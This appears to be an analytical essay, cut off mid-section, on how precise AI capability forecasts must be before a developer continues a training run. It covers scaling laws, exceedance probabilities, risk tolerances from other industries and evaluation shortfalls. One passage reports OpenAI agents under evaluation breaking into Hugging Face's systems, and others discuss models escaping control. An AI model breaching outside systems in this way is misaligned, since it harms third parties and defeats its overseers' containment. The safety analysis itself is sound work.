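# How precise AI capability forecasts must be to justify continuing a training run

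## What does a capability forecast have to do with the decision to continue a training run?

A capability forecast is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do once its training has ended. Developers began making these forecasts because the largest models cost too much to tune by trial and error, so engineers try their methods on small models and predict what the large one will do. Developers now also use forecasts for safety. If they know in advance how capable a model will become, they can in principle tell whether it will be dangerous, and continue training as long as it won't be. How far a developer can rely on this reasoning depends on how precise the forecast is. An estimate that is precise enough for planning a budget may be far too imprecise to rule out a model that can break into a hospital's computers.

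### How a model gets its abilities

A training run is one continuous stretch of training. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a run is either pretraining or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and code and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described the usual order in 2023 as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores are based on human raters' preferences. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. During either kind of run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals,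 called checkpoints, which staff can test while the run continues.

The basic measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, also known as log-perplexity: how badly the model predicts the next token, on average, in text or code that the developer kept out of the training data. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came in position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

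and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and a recent model at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

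A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss, or a test score, to the computation, data or model size that went into training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computation and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of computation removes, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The developer trains several small models by the same method, finds the values of a, b and c that fit them best, and reads off the loss of the large model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and reported that the prediction was accurate.

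Loss is only distantly related to anything a user or an attacker would notice. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, is more closely related. HumanEval, for example, measures how often a model can write short Python functions that work. A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or an outside evaluator says that severe harm becomes possible without further safeguards. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, set one such threshold for hacking, called Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming model Astra might meet this threshold.

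### The decision

At the start of a run, and again at each checkpoint, the developer can continue, wait until it has better safeguards, or stop and either use or abandon the model it has. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose to wait in August 2026, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather more evidence from smaller ones.

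A test of the latest checkpoint informs the decision to continue a training run but cannot settle it, because it doesn't measure the model that further training will produce. Any developer that continues is therefore relying on a forecast, even if it is only the unspoken assumption that the next checkpoint will resemble the last one.

Developers have begun to formalize this decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, holds that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration.) The guidelines call for a colleague outside the training team to write a dissenting report and allow each senior reviewer to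 veto the run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 for a Chinese financial news site. The documentation covers alignment training (training meant to keep the model's behaviour in line with its developer's intentions), the isolation of the model from outside systems, and live monitoring.

The decision still involves a forecast, though none of those three items is one, because safeguards have to suit the model that the run will produce. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking, at each stage from research to public release, whether the company's combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Before the run has finished, those capabilities have to be partly predicted.

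### The optimist argument

The claim that forecasts serve safety goes back to March 2023, when OpenAI announced *GPT-4*. The company said GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it had accurately predicted ahead of time. It aimed to refine the method to "predict and prepare for future capabilities increasingly far in advance", which it called "critical for safety". In the technical report, OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped other developers would do the same.

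Neither document says how accurate such predictions would have to be, or that an accurate one would make it safe to go on training. That further step belongs to what can be called the optimist argument. It needs two more terms. The margin is the distance between a model's forecast capability and the danger threshold. The forecast error is the actual capability minus the forecast one, so that a positive or upward error means a model more capable than its developer expected. The argument then runs as follows:

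1. Predictability: a model's performance scales predictably with what goes into training it, so the developer can forecast it.
2. Common scale: the developer can place danger thresholds on the same scale as the forecast.
3. Precision: the forecast error is smaller than the margin.
4. Action: the developer will act on the forecast, and will stop or wait when the forecast nears a threshold.

The run can therefore safely continue until the forecast nears a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale and the forecast is 90, which leaves a margin of 10. If the model comes out at 95, the forecast was 5 too low, but the model is still below the threshold. If it comes out at 102, it has crossed the threshold while its developer believed it was safely below.

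Parts of the argument found prominent support in the last months of 2026. Pachocki's essay proposes that developers agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a definite milestone. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but that there should be limits on how far it outstrips people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. Such a rule requires a common scale and a way to forecast that a model is about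 to pass the limit.

Others welcomed the measure, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around. Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman published his own model's score on OpenAI's test data. Both reactions support having a scale, but neither amounts to endorsing the conclusion that a run is safe until the forecast indicates otherwise. Pachocki doesn't go that far either. He expects new "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, and writes that he does not know what they will be.

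That admission concerns the link between the first two premises, because a developer can predict the loss well and still not know what a model with that loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a comment on an older debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, makes the same complaint. It describes a forecaster who can draw the perplexity line for a model of any size but has no idea which ability comes next. Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by putting the limit on the loss itself, so nobody has to translate a forecast of loss into a forecast of hacking skill to apply it. But somebody still has to make that translation to choose the limit. Pachocki did not name a first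 limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

Benchmark scores are more closely related to the dangers, but they are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), produced by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no consensus on how to predict progress in capabilities.

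Forecasts also have to cover more than they did when OpenAI made its statement. In 2023 the company wrote that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve its exam results, so a forecast of pretraining covered most of what mattered. Pachocki now says one weakness of perplexity is that it does not reflect chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, even though this reasoning drastically increases capabilities. A developer forecasting the capabilities of a 2026 model has to forecast the effects of training after pretraining too.

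### When one error may be too many

Most forecasters survive their mistakes. A weather service that misses a storm corrects its model and does better next time. The case against the optimist argument is that a good forecasting record would not be enough for AI developers, even if they built up one as good as a weather service's.

Suppose that a model could escape its developer's control, or do irreversible damage, at some level of capability above the danger threshold. If a forecast is too low by enough that the trained model reaches that level, there will be no later forecast to improve. The relevant quantity is therefore the exceedance probability, the chance that the trained model is above the threshold although the forecast put it below, not the average size of past errors. A short record is poor evidence about rare events. A method that fails badly once in twenty runs has about a one-in-five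 chance of getting through thirty runs without a bad failure.

Nobody has shown where such a level lies, if it exists, but the idea has support within the industry as well as among its critics. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its capabilities went far beyond what people can understand. A model can also be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

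Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because isolation and monitoring can still contain a dangerous model. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but OpenAI was able to respond to it. However, if the developer chose its safeguards to match the forecast, a forecast that was too low will also leave those safeguards too weak.

The other reply seems to me better, or at least harder to answer. No forecast brings the exceedance probability to zero, so an objector who demands zero rules out every training run, including runs that almost everyone regards as harmless. The objector therefore has to say what exceedance probability would be low enough. The optimist has to do the same, because nobody can observe whether the forecast's error is "smaller than the margin" until the run is over, and before then the developer has only a probability that it is.

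The precision premise therefore needs the most work. The first question is how small the typical forecast error must be, for a given margin, to keep the exceedance probability acceptably low. The second is whether the error bars of real forecasts are that small relative to the distance between today's models and the published thresholds. It also matters whether errors tend upward, and whether forecasters can correct for that. A less precise forecast might suffice if tests at each checkpoint catch surprises early enough. The predictability premise depends on how well developers have predicted test scores before training, and the common-scale premise depends on whether a predictable loss shows which abilities will appear. The evidence for the action premise is what developers have relied on when they continued or paused a run.

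## How small must the forecast error be for a given distance to the threshold?

Before a run ends, the optimist argument can only require that a forecast error as large as the margin be sufficiently unlikely. With a few assumptions, a developer can use this requirement to calculate how precise the forecast must be.

Let M be the margin, and suppose that forecast errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation s measures how widely the errors spread; about two thirds of them are smaller than s in either direction. The trained model crosses the danger threshold if the error is greater than M, so the exceedance probability is

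1 − Φ(M/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its average. Now let a be the highest exceedance probability that the developer will tolerate, and let z(1−a) be the number of standard deviations above the average that a normal quantity exceeds with probability a. The forecast is precise enough only if

s ≤ M / z(1−a)

Margins and errors can both be measured in months of progress, where one month of progress is the amount of capability that the best models have recently gained in a month. If a forecast puts the trained model 6 months of progress below the threshold, a developer that tolerates a 1 percent chance of crossing it needs s to be at most 6/z(0.99) = 6/2.33, or 2.6 months. For a 0.1 percent chance, the divisor is 3.09 and s can be at most 1.9 months.

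It is therefore not enough for the error to be usually smaller than the margin. If s is 4 months and the margin is 6 months, the typical error is smaller than the margin, but the model still crosses the threshold about one time in fifteen. The permitted error is proportional to the margin, so a developer 3 months from the threshold needs s to be at most 1.3 months for the same 1 percent risk. If forecasts tend to be too low by b months, M − b replaces M.

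### Uncertain thresholds and fat tails

So far we have treated the threshold as a sharp line, but most published thresholds are described in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about estimating AI risks, gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. The worry is real, but the phrase doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. A developer could therefore forecast a model's capability perfectly and still not know whether it would cross the threshold.

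Suppose the threshold's position is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and that this uncertainty is independent of the forecast error. The total spread is then √(s² + 2²). For a 1 percent tolerance, the total can be at most 2.58 months, which leaves √(2.58² − 2²) = 1.6 months for the forecast error. Better forecasting alone can't meet a 0.1 percent tolerance, because the total could be at most 1.9 months and the uncertainty about the threshold is already 2. The developer would have to define the threshold more precisely or stay further away from it.

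Assuming a bell curve is another weak point, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A forecasting method might work for years and then miss badly when a developer changes how it trains its models. Statisticians often represent such errors with Student's t-distribution, which looks like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets lower. With 3 degrees of freedom, 1 percent of errors are more than 4.54 times the distribution's scale above the centre, so the permitted scale falls to 6/4.54, or 1.3 months.

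Part of that fall comes from measuring the spread by scale instead of standard deviation. This distribution's standard deviation is √3 times its scale, so a scale of 1.3 months gives a standard deviation of 2.3 months, not far below the 2.6 months permissible with the bell curve. The fat tails matter much more at stricter tolerances. At 0.1 percent, the permissible scale is 0.6 months and the standard deviation is 1.0 months, about half the bell curve figure.

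A short record has the same effect even if the errors are normal. Forecasters have to estimate s from past errors, and a few errors may all have been small by luck. If they have only three and can assume that errors average zero, the next error divided by the root-mean-square of those three follows exactly the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. To justify continuing at a 1 percent tolerance, the root-mean-square error would then have to be at most 1.3 months with three past forecasts, or at most 2.2 months with ten.

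For a margin of 6 months, the largest permitted errors, in months of progress, are:

| Tolerated exceedance probability | Normal errors (standard deviation) | Normal errors, threshold uncertain by 2 months (standard deviation) | Fat-tailed errors, 3 degrees of freedom (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | no forecast suffices | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | no forecast suffices | 0.3 |
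| 1 in 10 million | 1.2 | no forecast suffices | 0.03 |

The forecasting method may also not apply to the next run. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 200, and that the model would then have a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold. This adds 0.25 percentage points to the exceedance probability, however small the method's usual errors are. A developer with a 1 percent tolerance can then continue only if s is at most 2.5 months, and one with a 0.1 percent tolerance can't continue at all.

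Finally, a developer usually watches for several dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, each with its own threshold, and the tolerance has to cover them all. If a 1 percent tolerance has to cover three thresholds, all 6 months away, each gets a third of a percent and s falls to 2.2 months. Risk also adds up across runs, so ten runs at 1 percent each carry an almost 10 percent chance that at least one model crosses a threshold. Regulators in other industries have also had to divide risk among hazards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, among them explosive debris and toxic release. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same total.

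### What exceedance probability is low enough?

A simple rule from decision theory gives the tolerance. If the developer continues, the expected cost is the exceedance probability p times H, the average harm if the model does cross. If the developer waits, it pays W, the cost of waiting. It should continue only if

p × H < W

which makes the tolerance a equal to W/H. To take invented figures, if waiting costs $2 billion and a crossing does $200 billion of harm on average, counting the many crossings that would do none, the developer should tolerate 1 percent. If the average harm is $2 trillion, it should tolerate 0.1 percent.

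Nobody can estimate the harm H to within a factor of ten, but how much that matters depends on the tails of the error distribution. With normal errors and a 6-month margin, making H ten times larger only reduces the permitted s from 2.6 to 1.9 months, so people who strongly disagree about the harm could nearly agree about how precise the forecast must be. With the fat-tailed errors, the same change cuts the permitted scale by more than half.

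The loss from waiting, W, includes what the public loses by getting a useful model later, as well as the developer's lost revenue. A developer that resumes three months later with the same forecast and the same safeguards has incurred W for nothing. Developers may object that waiting is pointless because a competitor will build the dangerous model first. Koessler and colleagues warn against including this in the estimate, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ideally, they would have regulators set the limits, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

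At the extreme, H is the death of everyone. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. If crossing the threshold had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, a run with a 1 percent exceedance probability would cause the same number of deaths in expectation. It's hard to think of a delay to one training run that would do comparable harm.

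### The risks that other industries tolerate

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries instead of calculating break-even points, with shipping as a notable exception. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces limits of this kind to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who developed the first formal risk analyses for nuclear power.

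The limits are much stricter than the 1 percent in the example. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of flying. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between these two limits, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

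Accidents that kill many people at once often have their own limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear regulators lower the limit in proportion to the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to 1 in a billion for a thousand. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would lower it in proportion to the number of deaths.

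Frontier AI has no comparable figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the aviation and nuclear figures with AI developers' practice of defining capability levels that trigger safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found in February 2025 that no developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Its example of such a statement is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance, because the policy only implied one through its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also propose no number, leaving that to regulators and public discussion.

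The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a yearly limit on extinction risk. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as arguing that if a nuclear meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, extinction can only be acceptable at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A few months later he put the factor at 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The exact factor matters little, because these comparisons are between a yearly limit and people's guesses at the total chance of catastrophe over no stated period. But even a 10 percent chance spread over a century would be about 0.1 percent a year, which is 100,000 times his more lenient limit.

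These figures limit the probability of a disaster, and crossing a threshold doesn't always lead to one. The tolerated exceedance probability is therefore the tolerated probability of the disaster divided by the probability that a crossing would cause it. With Russell's 1 in 100 million, one run a year and a one-in-ten chance that a crossing leads to extinction, it is 1 in 10 million. For a 6-month margin, normal errors would then need a standard deviation of at most 1.2 months, which sounds attainable. But this assumes that the bell curve is right more than five standard deviations from the centre, where no forecaster has any data. With the fat-tailed errors, the permitted scale is 0.03 months, or less than a day.

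### Is expected cost the right rule?

Russell doesn't want the risk weighed against the downsides of delay at all. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asks for "non-negotiable preconditions" and compares them to a barrier across a track, which a system may pass only once its developer has shown that it has the necessary safety properties. He says merely slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He was talking about releasing AI systems, but the same view could apply to training them.

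There is a good argument for treating irreversible harm differently. People who act on expected cost can usually count on good and bad outcomes averaging out over many decisions, but an irreversible catastrophe leaves no more decisions to make. A developer that waits too long can also resume the run, while one that continues too far may be unable to undo the harm. A defender of the break-even rule can reply that these are further harms from a crossing and belong in H. I think this is correct in principle but not much use in practice, because the tolerance then depends on a number that nobody can check, and a developer that wants to continue can always find reasons for a low one.

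Preconditions still require a number, though. Russell's own example of a barrier is the safety requirement for new aeroplanes, and aviation rules include a limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing that a system is safe enough always means showing that some probability is low enough. The difference is when somebody weighs the costs against the benefits. A common piece of advice is to ignore benefits when a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues take this advice to be about applying a limit, and say that whoever defines the limit should always consider the benefits. A developer could follow this by using the break-even rule to set its tolerance in advance, and then refusing to change it when a forecast is slightly too high.

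They also recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms. They think estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable for a risk limit to decide anything by itself, so for now they would rely primarily on capability thresholds and use risk limits to help choose them. They add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The margin formula has the same weakness, since a developer that can't increase its margin can always claim a smaller s.

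### How many clean forecasts does it take?

A developer's record is the obvious check on such a claim, but the record has to be very long. If the true rate of exceedances is p, the chance of getting through n comparable runs without one is (1−p)^n. A clean record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

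p ≈ 3/n

Twenty forecasts without an exceedance therefore rule out only exceedance rates above about 14 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a developer needs about 300 forecasts without an exceedance, or about 470 if one occurs. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, the developer needs about 3,000 without an exceedance. At ten large runs a year, collecting 300 forecasts would take thirty years, and the early runs would hardly be comparable with the late ones.

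The developer should count past forecast errors larger than its present margin, whether or not a threshold was nearby at the time. The absence of exceedances when models were years of progress away from any danger threshold is no evidence of accuracy, because even terrible forecasts couldn't have led to one. The developer could collect hundreds of forecasts cheaply by training small models, but it would then have to show that errors on small models resemble errors on the largest.

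Measuring the size of each error takes 280 fewer forecasts than counting failures, but only because it assumes the shape of the tail. If errors are normally distributed with mean zero, twenty forecasts with a root-mean-square error of about 1.9 months are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that s is below 2.6 months. Twenty errors may be enough to check that the normal distribution fits in the middle, but they are too few to check whether it fits the errors that occur one time in a hundred.

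### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The laboratories that look after the US nuclear arsenal have a similar problem, because they have to certify that the warheads would work but can't explode any to check. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the laboratories began developing a method for this in 2001, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each critical factor, they estimate the margin, which is its distance from the point at which it would fail, and how uncertain that margin is. GAO describes the aim as a margin "sufficiently larger than the uncertainty". The laboratories can express the result as the ratio of margin to uncertainty. A 2009 review by the National Academies describes this as an extension of the engineer's traditional safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure is designed to take to the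 largest load it is expected to bear.

The margin formula can be written the same way, as M/s ≥ z(1−a). A 1 percent tolerance then requires a ratio of at least 2.33, and a 0.1 percent tolerance requires at least 3.09. A ratio of 1 would leave a 16 percent chance of crossing the threshold. These conversions hold only if the uncertainty, s, is one standard deviation of a normal error. If s is instead a limit that the error will never exceed, any ratio above 1 is safe. So if a developer announces a margin of twice its uncertainty, readers can't work out the probability of crossing the threshold unless the developer also explains what it means by uncertainty.

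The weapons method does add two useful habits. First, it includes doubt about where failure begins in the margin's uncertainty, which AI developers could easily leave out. Second, it keeps a separate margin for each critical factor. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, contrasts the method with conventional error propagation, which combines the uncertainties in all the inputs into one uncertainty for the result. An AI model would have separate margins for hacking and for biological weapons, so that a large margin for one couldn't hide a small margin for the other.

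The uncertainty is still hard to estimate. The nuclear weapons laboratories had decades of tests to learn from, yet in 2008 a senior manager at one of them, Sandia, told the National Academies reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality". A rough forecast can be good enough if nobody needs the result to stay below a limit. According to the National Academies review, the designers of the first atomic bombs predicted the yields only to within a factor of two, and the military used the Hiroshima bomb without having tested that design.

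### When tests miss what a model can do

A capability forecast starts from measurements of existing models, and those measurements can be too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, have built a formal model of this. They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and give the evaluators' tests a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y in a model that is capable of it. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected. If the AI model's true level is Y, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some lower level y is

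F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

If r is the same at every level, this is exp(−r(Y − y)). The chance of missing a crossing then falls exponentially as the model goes further past the threshold, and the estimate is too low by about 1/r on average.

In the main illustration, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps and have just under a 10 percent chance of never detecting it. If the evaluators have hardly any tests for dangers above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40 percent of the time. If the threshold lies in that barely tested region, even evaluators who test the lower levels well miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

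A shortfall of this kind reduces the margin by the same amount. If tests understate today's models by one month of progress, a 6-month margin is really 5 months, and the permitted s for a 1 percent tolerance drops from 2.6 to 2.1 months. Bova and colleagues also simulate what happens when competition makes developers cut their spending on new tests. Early spending keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but they fall far behind actual capabilities just past the threshold. A developer in that position could be about to make a large error even if its past errors were all small.

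All these figures are illustrative. The model has no false alarms and only one dimension of danger. Bova and colleagues also say it is hard to work out the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), a follow-up, uses real data on costs and abilities. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Bova assumed that time horizons double every seven months, as they had in METR's data, and found that the cost of running a test task roughly doubles when its length doubles. A thorough evaluation therefore becomes more expensive as models improve. Bova then simulated evaluators on a limited budget who drop the hardest tasks first, to see when they would notice a model passing a time horizon of about two weeks.

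The answer depended on how evaluators scored the results. Those who fitted a curve of success against task length, as METR does, noticed the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. Those who used a weighted average of success rates noticed it late, and the more their budget shrank, the more likely they were to miss it entirely in the simulated period, which ended in 2030. Bova recommends the curve for this reason. However, he generated the simulated results from curves of the same form, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real models.

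## How accurately have test scores been predicted before training?

The best evidence about forecast errors comes from experiments in which researchers predict a large model's results from small models trained with the same data, network design and method of choosing settings. The models then differ in little except scale. A developer's next frontier model usually differs in other ways too, so the errors in these experiments are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

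### GPT-4

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extrapolated across a wider range of compute (the computation used in training) than the academic forecasts that followed. Shortly after the run started, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with ten thousand times less compute, using no partial results from the run itself. The GPT-4 technical report plots the outcome but doesn't state the size of the error.

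OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval's programming problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The pass rate for a problem is the chance that one attempt produces a working function. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law,

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible at very low pass rates. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 gains as much on this scale as one that goes from once in ten to every time. An ability that looks absent in an ordinary score can therefore already show a trend.

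The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

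That miss was in the harmless direction. The missing 15 problems are a bigger problem for the optimist argument, because a danger threshold typically describes something weaker models can't do. If small models never complete a certain kind of attack, however often they try, their pass rate is zero, its logarithm is undefined, and there is no curve to extend.

Trends can also reverse. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was wise based on its odds, not its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did better.

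### From compute to loss to score

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast predicted a score directly from compute. Many later forecasts first predict a loss from the size of the run, then convert that loss into a score. This approach is appealing because loss falls smoothly with scale, whereas a score may stay near chance, climb steeply and then level off. The conversion can also be fitted to every checkpoint of the small models, since each checkpoint provides both a loss and a score.

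Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested this method on two of the institute's own models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). The two target models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The "ladder" was 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The whole ladder used 3.2 percent as much compute as the smaller target and 1.3 percent as much as the larger.

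The first step fits the curve

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. Here L is the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions, instead of on general text. The second step fits an S-shaped curve,

score = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at the middle of the steep part, and a, b and k set the curve's height, position and steepness.

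An example shows what the steep part does to an error. HellaSwag is a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The fitted curve for it is

score = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

Suppose the forecast loss is 0.77, which the curve converts to a score of 62.5 percent. If the actual loss is 0.75, the loss forecast was off by less than 3 percent, but the score is 67.1 percent, 4.6 points above the forecast. Near a loss of 1.00, where models do little better than chance, the same error of 0.02 would change the score by only 1 point.

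An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ladder's fitted loss curve implies that reducing the loss from 0.77 to 0.75, a change of less than 3 percent, takes about twice the compute.

The actual forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points over eight tests for the smaller target model and 4.2 points for the larger. They were within about 2 points for both models on four of the tests, including MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects. The largest errors were on ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. The models scored 10.4 and 11.1 points above the forecast on its harder half, ARC-Challenge, and 8 and 10 points above it on the easier half. In all four cases, the predicted score was too low because the predicted loss was too high.

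The root-mean-square error was 5.2 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger. If errors were normally distributed with that spread, the margin formula implies that a developer that tolerated a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold on one of these tests would need a margin of 12 or 13 points. But the two ARC tests account for more than four fifths of the total squared error, which suggests that the distribution has fatter tails than a normal one. The eight forecasts for each model are also not independent, because they all concern the same model.

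The forecasters could have partly foreseen that ARC would be a problem, because noisy scores make a test harder to predict, and they could measure how much a small model's results varied between neighbouring checkpoints. Across ten tests, the noise in the loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to score. But ARC-Challenge ranked only sixth for noise in the loss, even though it had the largest error of the ten in the combined forecast for the smaller target.

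Bhagia and colleagues also tried using loss on general web text as the intermediate step. For the smaller target, this cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9, but tripled the error on HellaSwag to 3.7. Both methods were reasonable, yet their forecasts for ARC-Challenge differed by roughly 10 points. A developer with two such forecasts might be tempted to believe the one that lets the run continue.

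### When the small models can only guess

All these forecasts were for tests scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. The more familiar format is to show the model the options and ask for a letter. The ladder could not predict scores in this format because the small models scored no better than chance. The two large models also started at chance, then improved rapidly on all the tests at once, after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller of the two and about 20,000 for the larger.

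To forecast the final MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the large models' own training runs, from as late as halfway through the smaller model's run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's. The errors were then only 0.3 and 0.4 points. But forecasts that need this much of a run can't inform the decision to start it, and the useful checkpoints began only after the rapid improvement was over.

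On MMLU, the models may have had the knowledge all along and only learned to express it as a letter, since the other format showed it rising smoothly. The same explanation would reassure a developer about a dangerous ability only if the developer had found the smooth measure before the ability appeared.

### Averages and single tests

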